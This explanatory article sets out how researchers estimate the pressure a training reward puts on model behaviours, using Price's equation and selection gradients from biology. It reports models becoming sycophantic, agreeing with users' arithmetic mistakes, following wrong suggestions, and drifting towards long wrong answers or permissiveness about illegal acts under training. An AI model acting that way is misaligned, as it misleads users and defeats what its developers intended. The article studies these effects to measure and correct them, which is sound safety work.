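# Measuring how strongly a training objective pushes on a behaviour

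## What effective optimisation pressure means

Effective optimisation pressure is how strongly, and in which direction, training changes how often a model shows a behaviour, whether or not the developers intended the change. Developers train language models by scoring their outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Outputs also have many properties that the developers didn't mean to score, and training makes some of these more common too. Researchers can estimate the pressure on a property from a sample of outputs and their scores, using statistics that evolutionary biologists developed to study natural selection.

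Suppose a chatbot sometimes agrees with a user's mistake. A user writes that 58 times 6 makes 344 and asks for help with the next step. In most replies the chatbot points out that the product is 348, but in some it carries on from 344. Its developers then train it further on a helpfulness score that has no term for agreement. Whether this makes it agree more or less often depends on which of its replies score higher, and developers do not always predict the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning readier to please users at the expense of good advice. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

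The user's message is the *prompt* and the chatbot's reply is the *response*. Responses to the same prompt vary, and the *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *reward* is a number assigned to each response during training, which adjusts the model to raise it. Sometimes a program computes the reward, for instance by checking an answer, but often it comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on comparisons in which people or AI judges picked the better of two responses. A *trait* is any property of a response that someone can score, such as its length or its agreement with the user's mistake. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) defines the *trait level* as the average trait score over the policy's responses. If agreement counts as 1 and correction as 0, and 20 responses in 100 agree, the trait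 level is 0.2.

### How training favours some responses over others

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces a batch of responses, each response gets a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal end point of this process. There, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the reward and β is the *tilt strength*. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7 at β = 1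 and about 7.4 at β = 2.

Best-of-N does not change the model's parameters. The system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and shows the user only the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger pressure, because users see only responses from the very top of the reward range, and any trait common among those responses becomes common in what users read. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions into which they had inserted a user's mistake. As N grew, agreement with the mistake rose where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and fell where correcting replies did.

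Filtered fine-tuning is a cruder method in which developers sample many responses, discard those below a reward cut-off and train the model to imitate the rest. Suppose 20 of 100 replies agree with the mistake, and the filter keeps 14 of those 20 and 36 of the 80 that correct it. Agreement then makes up 14 of the 50 surviving replies, or 28 per cent. A model that imitates them well will move from 20 per cent agreement towards 28, even if the developers wrote no rule about agreement.

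### Wants, rewards, surrogates and behaviour

The statement that a developer "trained the model to be helpful" can have at least four meanings, and much confusion about side effects comes from switching between them.

One quantity is how well a reply does what the designers want. In the running example, they want replies that are correct and useful, including to people who have made a mistake. They cannot observe this for every reply, so they use a measurable reward instead.

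A reward's name does not establish which behaviour it favours. Shapira and colleagues instructed a model to agree or to correct, sampled 64 replies of each kind to each of their questions, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The replies may differ from what the model would write without those instructions, but the scores are hard to reconcile with a reward that simply tracks accuracy.

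*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the reward and what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the designers' true objective would rank responses. A reward can therefore use a different scale without being misspecified, as long as it doesn't change the ranking, for example by scoring a pleasant wrong answer above a correct one. The GPT-4o update looks like a case of misspecification. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, and people can like being told they are right when they are wrong.

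The training algorithm optimises a *surrogate objective* rather than either of these directly. It computes this objective from the reward by normalising, clipping and penalising. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. As *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets out, it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then clips the incentive to change a probability too far in one update, and subtracts a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) accordingly describes GRPO as optimising a "whitened" reward.

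Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each question gets eight responses. When six of the eight are right, each right answer gets a normalised score of about 0.58. When only one is right, it gets about 2.65, so the push is more than four times as strong for the same reward. When all eight responses earn the same reward, there is no push. Pressure can also come from the algorithm alone. The standard form of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, which softens the penalty on long wrong answers, as *BFS-PO* (2026) explains. A policy can therefore drift towards long wrong answers even when the reward ignores length. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, divides by the total length of all the responses in the group instead.

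The remaining candidate is the change in behaviour itself, measured as the trait level after training minus the level before. Soubki and colleagues show most clearly that this change can diverge from the reward. They trained a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a note that someone had suggested a particular option. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Between runs they varied how often the suggestion was right. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. This effect was almost absent in models whose suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, and in models trained without suggestions. This is probably because guessing among four options succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so a model that is weak at arithmetic does better by following a suggestion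 that is right half the time.

The reward in that experiment ranked correct answers above wrong ones, so it was not misspecified in any ordinary sense. The unwanted behaviour rose because following the suggestion correlated with being correct on those training questions. A sound reward therefore does not guarantee harmless pressure, and measurement has to target effective pressure, the link from the reward to the change in behaviour. The model's motives are a separate question. A model might follow suggestions because it defers to people, or because it has learned that suggestions in this quiz format tend to be right. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

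### Total and direct pressure

The *total pressure* on a trait is its covariance with reward among the policy's own responses. It is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to get higher reward, for whatever reason. *Direct pressure*, written g, comes from comparing responses that differ in the trait but match on the other measured traits.

Suppose that a reward model gives 2 to a warm reply and 1 to a curt one, whether the reply agrees with the user or corrects them, and that 80 per cent of agreeing replies are warm, against 30 per cent of correcting replies. Agreeing replies then average 1.8 and correcting replies 1.3. Total pressure on agreement is positive, and training will at first raise it. Direct pressure on agreement is zero, because the half-point advantage disappears when warm replies are compared only with warm ones and curt replies only with curt ones. Agreement is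 *hitchhiking*, the term Soubki and colleagues use when a trait that the reward does not target changes because it occurs together with what earns reward. Total pressure is the better guide to what will happen, and direct pressure to what needs repair. However, if warmth had not been measured, the whole half point would have been attributed to agreement, so direct pressure, g, shows a cause only under further assumptions.

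Both quantities come from biology. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) treats "selection in general" mathematically. Chance effects aside, the change in a gene's frequency in a population over one generation equals the covariance between the gene's frequency in each individual and that individual's number of offspring, divided by the mean number of offspring. Price pointed out that the formula also applies outside genetics. If the chance of passing a course varies with IQ, it gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start and those who finish. For the filter described earlier, the covariance between agreeing and surviving is 0.04 and the survival rate is 0.5, so the formula gives the rise of 8 percentage points.

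*The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) regresses relative fitness, an individual's reproductive success divided by the population average, on several correlated traits at once. Each trait's coefficient is its selection gradient, which corresponds to direct pressure. The shift in the trait's mean is its selection differential, which corresponds to total pressure. One example in the paper is a population of bugs after a storm, for which *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) gives gradients of −0.74 for wing length and +0.58 for thorax size. A large thorax helped a bug of given wing length, but bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have long wings, so the total pressure on thorax size was negative. *Morphology, Performance and Fitness* (Arnold, 1983) proposes measuring an intermediate step between trait and fitness. For example,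 a snake's jaw bones affect how large a prey it can swallow, which in turn affects its fitness. Researchers can measure swallowing in a laboratory even when they can't count descendants, but this substitutes for measuring fitness only if swallowing does affect fitness.

Lande and Arnold also separated selection from inheritance, and the same distinction applies to training. An analyst can measure the pressure on a chatbot's agreement from responses and rewards without knowing anything about the network's internals. How much the network changes under that pressure depends on the algorithm, the number of updates and what the network generalises from them.

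### What an estimate is for

The most ambitious use is to predict side effects before a run. Teams often edit a reward model to reduce padding or heavy formatting, and normally learn whether the edit worked only after hundreds of GPU-hours of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, computed the covariance between response features and the change in reward from each edit. They fixed their forecasts before doing 54 training runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. For 20 changes, the forecasts agreed on the direction across all six starting policies, and all 20 went in that direction. The method accounted for 82 per cent of the standardised change. These results exclude two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule set beforehand, because response length grew out of control during training, so they apply only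 to edits that did not cause this.

Explaining a change after training is easier than predicting it, because the analyst has the trained policy to examine. Soubki and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the same responses before and after each update, then added up the covariances between these changes and the trait. The totals came within 0.033 of the measured change in suggestion-following in every condition. They describe the method as accounting and say it does not forecast a run.

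An estimate of this pressure can also guide a correction. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement. That penalty is zero where the reward does not favour agreement. They prove this result but did not train a model with the penalty. If training raises agreement only because agreeing responses tend to be warmer, a developer might do better to collect comparisons that include warm corrections.

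In practice the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Fix the starting policy, the reward and a set of prompts on which the behaviour can appear, such as questions that contain a user's mistake.
2. Choose the traits, including any that are likely to travel with the one of interest, and settle how to score them.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt and record their rewards and trait scores.
4. Compute each trait's covariance with reward, then regress reward on all the traits together.
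5. Edit responses so that, as nearly as possible, only the trait changes, and see whether the reward moves.
6. Check whether the score in hand is a fair substitute for the surrogate objective, and for what the designers want.
7. Compare the estimates with the change in trait level over real training runs.
8. Sample again as the policy moves, since responses from the old policy describe the new one less and less well.
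9. If the pressure is unwelcome, penalise the trait or repair the reward, and then measure all the traits again, including those that nobody penalised.

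## How reward turns into a change in behaviour

The level of a trait rises during training if the responses that gain probability have more of the trait than the responses that lose it. Price's equation expresses this as an exact identity. By adding an assumption about how reward sets the new probabilities, an analyst can use the equation and the starting policy's responses to forecast the change before training begins.

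### One training step

Soubki and colleagues derive the equation for a single training step. Let ω be a response's probability after the step divided by its probability before it, so that a response that becomes twice as likely has ω = 2. Let s be the response's trait score and T the trait level, and let E stand for an average over the old policy's responses. Then:

1. The old trait level is E[s].
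2. The new trait level is E[ωs], because multiplying each old probability by ω gives the new one.
3. The average of ω is 1, because the new probabilities must also sum to one.
4. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. So Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − 1 × E[s], which is the new trait level minus the old.

The only condition is that the new policy gives no probability to responses that were impossible under the old one. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary meets this condition because it gives every string of words a nonzero probability.

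If a share p of responses have a yes-or-no trait, the trait's covariance with any other quantity is p(1 − p) times the quantity's average among responses with the trait minus its average among those without it. If a chatbot's rate of agreeing with the user's mistake rises from 20 to 24 per cent, ω averages 1.2 among agreeing replies and 0.95 among correcting ones. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, which equals the rise of 4 percentage points.

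So far each response has kept the same trait score throughout. If the score of a given response changes by Δs during the step, the full equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The second term is the average change in score over the new policy's responses. In biology, this term accounts for offspring that differ from their parents. *The Price equation program* (2018) sets it to zero for individuals that keep their type from one generation to the next.

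The second term is zero for traits read from a model's outputs, as long as the scoring rule stays fixed. For example, a reply that accepts 344 as the product of 58 and 6 agrees with the user's mistake whichever version of the model wrote it. If a team replaced its AI judge halfway through a run, the same replies could get different scores, and the second term would then no longer be zero.

Traits read from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, are less stable. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations and score a response by how far its activations point that way. Training can rotate the direction in which the model represents the concept, and then the same text gets a different score. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by measuring activations at a middle layer of a small model and training only the layers above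 it. They concede that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. Without freezing, the analyst has to refit the direction at each checkpoint, which makes it hard to tell whether the model's behaviour or the measurement has changed.

### From rewards to a forecast

Price's equation does not include reward, and computing ω requires the updated policy. Forecasting therefore requires a rule for computing ω from the reward instead.

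Shapira and colleagues take the rule from the usual training objective, which is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base policy, the policy before training. The ideal end point, as before, is an exponential tilt of the base policy. Its ω is exp(βr)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's responses to a prompt. A line of algebra confirms that this tilted policy is optimal, because any policy's score on the objective equals

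(log Z − its KL divergence from the tilted policy) / β

Z does not depend on which policy training chooses, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so no other policy scores as high. Substituting the tilted policy's ω into Price's equation gives

ΔT = Cov(s, exp(βr)) / Z

Everything on the right comes from the base policy, so the forecast does not require updating a single parameter.

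When β is small, exp(βr) and Z are close to 1 + βr and 1 respectively, so the change is approximately β·Cov(s, r). This is why the covariance with reward is the measure of total pressure. The covariance stays the same when a constant is added to every reward, but it doubles when every reward is doubled, which has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β. Covariances from two reward models are therefore comparable only when their rewards are on a common scale.

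The tilt acts on each prompt separately, so the analyst has to compute the covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts. Suppose simple factual questions earn high rewards whatever the reply, and also draw more agreement. Pooling all the responses would then give a positive covariance between agreement and reward. But if agreeing and correcting replies to the same question earn the same reward, the tilt leaves agreement unchanged.

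### A common trait and a rare one

Suppose the chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, and that the average reward is 1.0 for replies that agree and 0.5 for replies that correct the mistake. The covariance between agreeing and reward is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. Multiplying this by β = 0.5 gives a linear forecast that the rate of agreement will rise by 4 percentage points, to 24 per cent.

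The exact answer depends on how rewards vary within each group. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply earns 1.0 and every correcting reply earns 0.5, so the tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β). At β = 0.5, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.32, which means the chatbot agrees in 24.3 per cent of replies. The table compares the two calculations for this chatbot and for one that initially agrees once in a thousand replies.

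| β | From 20%, linear | From 20%, exact | From 0.1%, linear | From 0.1%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 24.3% | 0.125% | 0.128% |
| 4 | 52% | 65% | 0.30% | 0.73% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 0.60% | 12.9% |

The linear forecast is good at β = 0.5 but poor at β = 4. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as β increases, the trait level changes at a rate equal to the covariance under the policy tilted to the current β. In the example, this rate is p(1 − p) × 0.5, where p is the current share of agreeing replies. The rate grows until p reaches 50 per cent and then shrinks, so the true path is an S-shaped curve. The linear forecast uses the starting rate throughout, so beyond β = 10 it gives a share above 100 per cent.

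The same factor explains why a rare trait barely moves at first. With a base rate of 0.1 per cent, the covariance is about 0.0005, 160 times smaller than before, although the reward favours agreement just as much. At β = 4, the odds of agreement grow 7.4-fold for both chatbots, but agreement rises by 45 percentage points in the earlier example and by only about 0.6 in this one. A small covariance can therefore mean that the reward barely differs with the trait, or that it strongly favours a trait the policy seldom shows. A higher β distinguishes the two cases, because the rare trait reaches 50 per cent at β of about 14, while a trait with no reward advantage would still be at 0.1 per cent. The gap in mean reward is therefore worth recording alongside the covariance.

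A trait near 100 per cent is as hard to move as one near zero, since p(1 − p) is small at both ends. Shapira and colleagues conclude that when the base policy is confident of the answer to a factual question, whatever the user believes, there is almost no variation for the reward to act on.

If rewards vary more within one group than the other, this can matter even more than the curve. If half of the agreeing replies earn 2 and half earn 0, their average reward is still 1.0, and the covariance and both linear forecasts from 20 per cent stay the same. But the exact level becomes 26.6 per cent at β = 0.5 and 98 per cent at β = 4, because the exponential gives most of its weight to the replies that earn 2. If the correcting replies had the long upper tail instead, strong pressure could reduce agreement instead of increasing it.

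In practice β is uncertain. Its nominal value comes from the KL penalty, but developers often stop a run well short of the optimum, when the policy has tilted less than the penalty would allow. The same theorem also applies to the reward, so average reward rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of reward. For weak pressure, β therefore cancels, and the trait changes by roughly Cov(s, r) divided by Var(r) per unit of reward gained. In the example with constant rewards, the variance is 0.04 and the ratio is 2, so a gain of 0.02 in average reward goes with a rise of 4 percentage points in agreement. A team that knows roughly how much reward a run usually gains can use this ratio to forecast the change in the trait without knowing β.

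### Best-of-N

Best-of-N fits the same equation with a different ω. Let U be a response's reward quantile, the share of the base policy's responses that earn no more than it does. The response beats N − 1 independent rivals with probability U^(N−1), and it has N chances to be in the draw, so ω = N·U^(N−1). With N = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely to reach the user and a response at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, while a median response almost disappears. Price's equation then gives the theorem of Shapira and colleagues:

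ΔT = N·Cov(s, U^(N−1))

This formula does not assume idealised training, because the model's parameters never change. It also depends only on how the reward ranks responses to the same prompt, so stretching the top of the reward scale would not change the outcome of best-of-N, though it would change the tilted policy.

The formula requires rewards without ties. The proof by Shapira and colleagues assumes a unique winner, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) assumes that every response has a different reward. The constant-reward example violates this assumption, since all agreeing replies tie with one another and so do all correcting replies. With N = 4, the formula gives 51 per cent for agreement. The correct figure is 59 per cent, because the system shows a correcting reply only when all four draws are correcting, which has a probability of 0.8 to the fourth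 power, or about 0.41.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give a weight that uses two ranks. F is the share of base responses that score at or below the response, F⁻ is the share that score strictly below it, and

ω = (F^N − F⁻^N) / (F − F⁻)

The correction was introduced for repeated draws of an identical response, but it also holds for different responses with equal rewards if the system breaks ties at random. In the example, it gives 2.95 for agreeing replies and 0.51 for correcting ones, and the covariance then produces the correct 59 per cent. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes an equivalent correction by spreading tied responses at random over the range of quantiles they jointly occupy. The correction is essential when a program marks answers only as right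 or wrong, because nearly every response then ties with others. Ties are rare when a reward model outputs finely graded scores.

Because these weights depend only on ranks, the analyst needs only samples from the model, not the probabilities it assigns to its own responses. The analyst can therefore study even a commercial model behind a restricted interface. Schweisthal and colleagues use the same pool of samples for every N by averaging over all subsets of size N.

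Unlike the exponential tilt, best-of-N can multiply a trait level by at most N, because no response's weight can exceed N. With N = 16, a trait at 0.1 per cent can reach at most 1.6 per cent, however strongly the reward favours it.

### When responses share parameters

The KL-regularised forecast treats the policy as a table in which the probability of each response to each prompt can be adjusted separately. Shapira and colleagues call their problem "unparameterized" and list exact optimisation among their idealisations. In a neural network, every response's probability depends on the same parameters, so training cannot raise the probability of one response without also changing others.

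Plain gradient ascent shows what replaces the covariance. Let J be the expected reward on the training prompts. Its gradient, ∇J, lists how fast J rises as each parameter increases, and the algorithm changes the parameters by η∇J, where η is the learning rate. The trait level has its own gradient, ∇T. To first order,

ΔT ≈ η × (∇T · ∇J)

where the dot is the inner product: multiply the two gradients parameter by parameter and add up the results. The trait rises if the parameter changes that raise reward also, on balance, raise the trait. With GRPO, J stands for an objective built from normalised rewards rather than for expected reward.

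Most developers do not use plain gradient ascent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a common form for learning algorithms and natural selection:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the list of parameters, f is the force towards better performance, M is a matrix that rescales that force, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Frank starts from Price's equation for a population of alternative parameter settings, rather than of responses. He regresses fitness on the parameters, so f is the list of regression coefficients and M is the parameters' covariance matrix, as in the biologists' equation for selection on several traits. As the population narrows to a single setting, the regression coefficients become gradients, and M then depends on the algorithm. Plain gradient ascent leaves f unchanged, while Adam, an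 optimiser widely used to train neural networks, rescales the force on each parameter separately.

Frank describes the law as a way of partitioning change, so it does not by itself predict what a given run will do, but it does show how the choice of optimiser affects the result. Ignoring momentum and noise, the change in the trait becomes η × (∇T · M∇J), where M is the matrix by which the optimiser multiplies the gradient ∇J. Because M can change the direction of the step, the same reward could in principle raise a trait under one optimiser and lower it under another.

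The covariance formula follows when M is chosen to give the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes how, for a table of probabilities, such a step multiplies each probability by the exponential of its value and then rescales them all to sum to one. This is an exponential tilt with β equal to the learning rate η, so to first order the trait moves by η·Cov(s, r).

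Plain gradient ascent differs from the tilt even in a table. It moves each response's score in proportion to its current probability, so training changes common responses faster than rare ones. In a table with only two entries, agreeing and correcting, a trait at 20 per cent at first moves about 160 times as fast as one at 0.1 per cent under the tilt, and about 26,000 times as fast under plain gradient ascent.

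A behaviour can also become more common without earning more reward than the alternatives. The tilt preserves the odds between two equally rewarded responses, but *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that the plain gradient makes the more common of two correct answers more likely relative to the other. If warm and curt corrections both earn full marks and warm ones start out more common, warmth can spread among the corrections.

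When prompts share parameters, rewarding a response to one prompt also changes the probability of similar responses to others. Li and colleagues write the change in a response's log-probability as a sum over training prompts. Each prompt contributes a covariance between its rewards and a measure of similarity, which is the inner product of the gradients of two responses' log-probabilities. If every prompt had its own parameters, the contributions from other prompts would be zero.

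Some evidence suggests that such spillover is broad in language models. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derives the same kind of sum for individual tokens, the word fragments a model generates, and compares the internal feature vectors of different samples. Their average cosine similarity, which would be 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.61 in one model of about three billion parameters and 0.66 in another. When no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, one of the two components of the similarity measure favours the rewarded token above all others in every context. Rewarding replies that open with "You're right" would then tend to make that opening more likely on unrelated prompts too, unless the other component offset it.

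Li and colleagues isolated the effect of sharing in a very small transformer trained on 64 multiplication questions. The checking program gave equal reward to the right answer and one wrong answer for each question. Under the tilt, the wrong answers' share of all rewarded answers should stay at its starting value of about 13 per cent. The researchers varied how many questions accepted the same wrong answer. In GRPO runs, the share fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them. Training on one question changes an answer's probability on every question, raising it if that question accepts the answer and lowering it if not.

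In a matched comparison using Adam, the researchers gave each question its own copy of the network, and the dependence on the number of questions disappeared. A strong KL penalty, equivalent to β of about 3.3, also brought the single-question case back to the predicted share, though accuracy fell from 98 to 82 per cent. The network has only about 100,000 parameters and its answers are two digits long, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models. The experiment shows that sharing parameters can, on its own, push a trait in either direction.

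Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a more direct warning in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions themselves are the same under both labels. They then trained the model on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent and accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero, because training had made the model more likely to answer as Alice regardless of the label.

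An analyst who sampled responses to the B questions and computed the covariance between correctness and reward would have found it positive and wrongly predicted an improvement. The team built this model to fail, and ordinary models may rarely separate two kinds of question so cleanly. But an analyst could easily make the same mistake with a real chatbot by measuring pressure on one set of prompts and training on another.

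Price's equation is still exact in all these cases, because its ω comes from the actual probabilities before and after the step. Only the forecast depends on how the parameters connect one response to another. Developers with access to the weights can test that connection before training by computing the inner product of the trait's gradient on the prompts they care about and the reward's gradient on the prompts they plan to train on. If the inner product were negative, the first small step of plain gradient ascent would lower the trait on the prompts they care about, even if the covariance were positive.

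## Choosing and scoring the traits

Every forecast in the previous section took the trait scores and rewards as given. To obtain them, an analyst must choose which traits to score, which prompts to use, which policy should answer them and how to turn each response into a number. A poor choice can bias the result, and a larger sample will not correct the bias.

### Which traits, on which responses

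The analyst first lists the behaviour of concern, defined narrowly. In the running example, the trait should be "accepts the user's mistake", because "agrees with the user" would also count replies that endorse a correct claim. The analyst then adds properties that might accompany this behaviour and be rewarded in their own right, such as warmth, length and confidence. If such a property is left out, the regression can attribute its effect to a trait on the list.

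Pressure arises on the training prompts, so the analyst should collect rewards on a random sample of them. If few of the sampled prompts contain a user's mistake, the analyst can add more that do and give them less weight in the average. The trait level should be measured on a second set of prompts that training never uses. Soubki and colleagues measured suggestion-following on a fixed set of 512 arithmetic questions, with suggestions worded in ways that did not occur in training.

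The responses should come from the policy that is about to be trained, because the averages in Price's equation are taken over that policy's responses. Suppose the policy accepts the user's mistake 20 per cent of the time, but the responses come from a stronger model that accepts it 2 per cent of the time. Even if the reward favours agreement equally in both sets, the covariance will be about eight times too small. The traits may also occur together differently in the other model's responses.

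Sampling temperature matters for a similar reason. Lowering it makes likely words even more likely. If whether a response agrees or corrects depends on a single word, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a 20 per cent rate of agreement falls to about 6 per cent. Soubki and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not exclude unlikely words, so that their samples followed the same probabilities they used in the equation. A team whose training run samples at a different temperature should measure at that temperature.

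Each prompt also needs several responses, because the tilt acts within prompts and a covariance can't be estimated from a single response. When there are only a few responses, the analyst should divide the summed products by one less than the number of responses. With two responses, dividing by the full number would halve the estimate.

### What each instrument can miss

A rule is the simplest way to score a trait. Soubki and colleagues read the option letter from each answer and checked whether it matched a wrong suggestion. A model that ignores suggestions and guesses among four options would still match a quarter of the time, so they asked each question again with a different wrong suggestion and subtracted the rate at which the model still picked the original option. If the model picks B in 40 per cent of replies when the user suggests B, and in 15 per cent when the user suggests C, the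 score is 0.25. Rules take little compute and give the same score every time, but they detect only what their author described. This one would miss a chatbot that praises a mistaken method before correcting the sum.

A model judge is a language model that scores responses against a written description of the trait. It can score traits that no simple rule captures, but its errors are harder to see. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) gave its judge a rubric and example responses, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. Fifteen crowdworkers then scored responses using similar materials. Over 400 judgments, the correlation between human and model scores was 0.497. Some of the disagreement may come from the crowdworkers, and the paper's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, is small and old by current standards.

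That comparison covered a range of training objectives and does not establish how well judges recognise sycophancy. A particular difficulty with sycophancy is that a judge that misses the user's mistake cannot tell a sycophantic answer from a correct one. Giving the judge the correct answer removes that source of error, but teams should still check the judge against human labels on their own prompts.

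Linear probes score a response from the model's activations instead of its text. The analyst collects responses labelled as agreeing or correcting, finds a direction in activation space that separates them, and uses it to score new responses. A probe might detect agreement too subtle for a rule. But if the agreeing examples were also warmer, the direction may partly represent warmth. Testing the probe on warm corrections and curt agreements would show this. Training can also rotate the direction, as the previous section explained.

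A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Soubki and colleagues used one with 32,768 features and scored each response by a feature's highest activation at any point in it. To choose features to track, they looked for correlations between these scores and correct answers on 150 maths questions, with eight responses to each. They checked the strongest correlations on another 150 questions, which was necessary because the largest of thousands of correlations will be partly due to chance. The five most positive correlations averaged 0.26 on the first set and 0.23 on the second.

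These features may not correspond to any behaviour a person would name, and one behaviour may be spread over several features. The researchers considered only features active in at least 10 per cent of responses, which would exclude most rare behaviours. Scoring a response by its highest activation also partly measures its length, because a feature has more chances to activate strongly in a longer response.

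### Finding a trait nobody listed

An analyst who writes the list by hand can include only the traits that come to mind. Chen and colleagues developed a method called Obj-Disco that uses a language model to suggest more. It requires the reward and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In its standard form it works as follows:

1. Sample 100 prompts. For each, compute the squared gap between the actual reward and the reward predicted from the objectives found so far, averaged over the checkpoints. Keep the 25 prompts with the largest gaps.
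2. Show a "proposer" language model how the responses to these prompts change from one checkpoint to the next, three prompts at a time. Ask it for two new objectives per batch, each a short phrase such as "increase response length and verbosity".
3. Have a judge score the responses on each candidate. Using the earlier checkpoints, fit the reward as a weighted sum of the existing objectives and one candidate, allowing no negative weights. Select the candidate that gives the best predictions on the last checkpoint.
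4. Reject the selected objective if a panel of judges scores it too differently from the first judge, or if its average score does not follow a smooth trend over training.
5. Repeat until the list reaches the chosen length.

The search is greedy, so each round adds whatever best explains the remaining error and does not remove earlier choices. The panel in step 4 is a weak safeguard because it has only two members, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, normally does the original scoring.

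To test the method, Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the discovered objectives. They divided each policy's average true reward by that of a policy trained on the true reward. The ratio exceeded 90 per cent both for rewards built from three known objectives and for public reward models. This ratio does not measure the share of reward variance explained. If training on the true reward raised the average from 8 to 10, a policy that had learned nothing would score 80 per cent.

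A comparison by human participants is more informative about behaviour. Participants saw a response from the originally trained model and picked the most similar of four other responses. They picked the response from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.1 per cent for the policy trained on objectives that a model had proposed in a single pass and 20.6 per cent for the model before training.

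Another test is directly relevant to unlisted traits. The team trained a model with a public reward model for helpfulness and ran each discovery method 34 times. In 20 runs, Obj-Disco found an objective that a judge flagged as misaligned, such as greater permissiveness about illegal acts. The single-pass method never did. Selecting from a fixed list of 15 objectives succeeded in 15 runs, which is not clearly worse than Obj-Disco, but a proposer model had also helped to write that list. When Obj-Disco used random prompts instead of those with the most unexplained reward, it succeeded in 11 runs. The full method missed the problem in 14 of its 34 runs, or about two in five. If runs are independent, three in a row would all miss it about 7 per cent of the time.

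The method works only after training, so a team that wants a forecast would need checkpoints from an earlier or shorter run. Its descriptions may also be hard to match to behaviour. Participants who saw example responses picked the right objective from four options 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The analyst should treat each objective as a candidate trait and score it on new responses.

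### Inferring the reward from outputs

When the reward is unavailable, an auditor can try inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward that would explain a model's behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained models of 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic text. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original, and fitted a scoring layer to score the non-toxic ones higher. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. Because the researchers had sorted the pairs by toxicity, this shows that the method can recover a trait the auditor already suspects, but not that it would find an unknown one.

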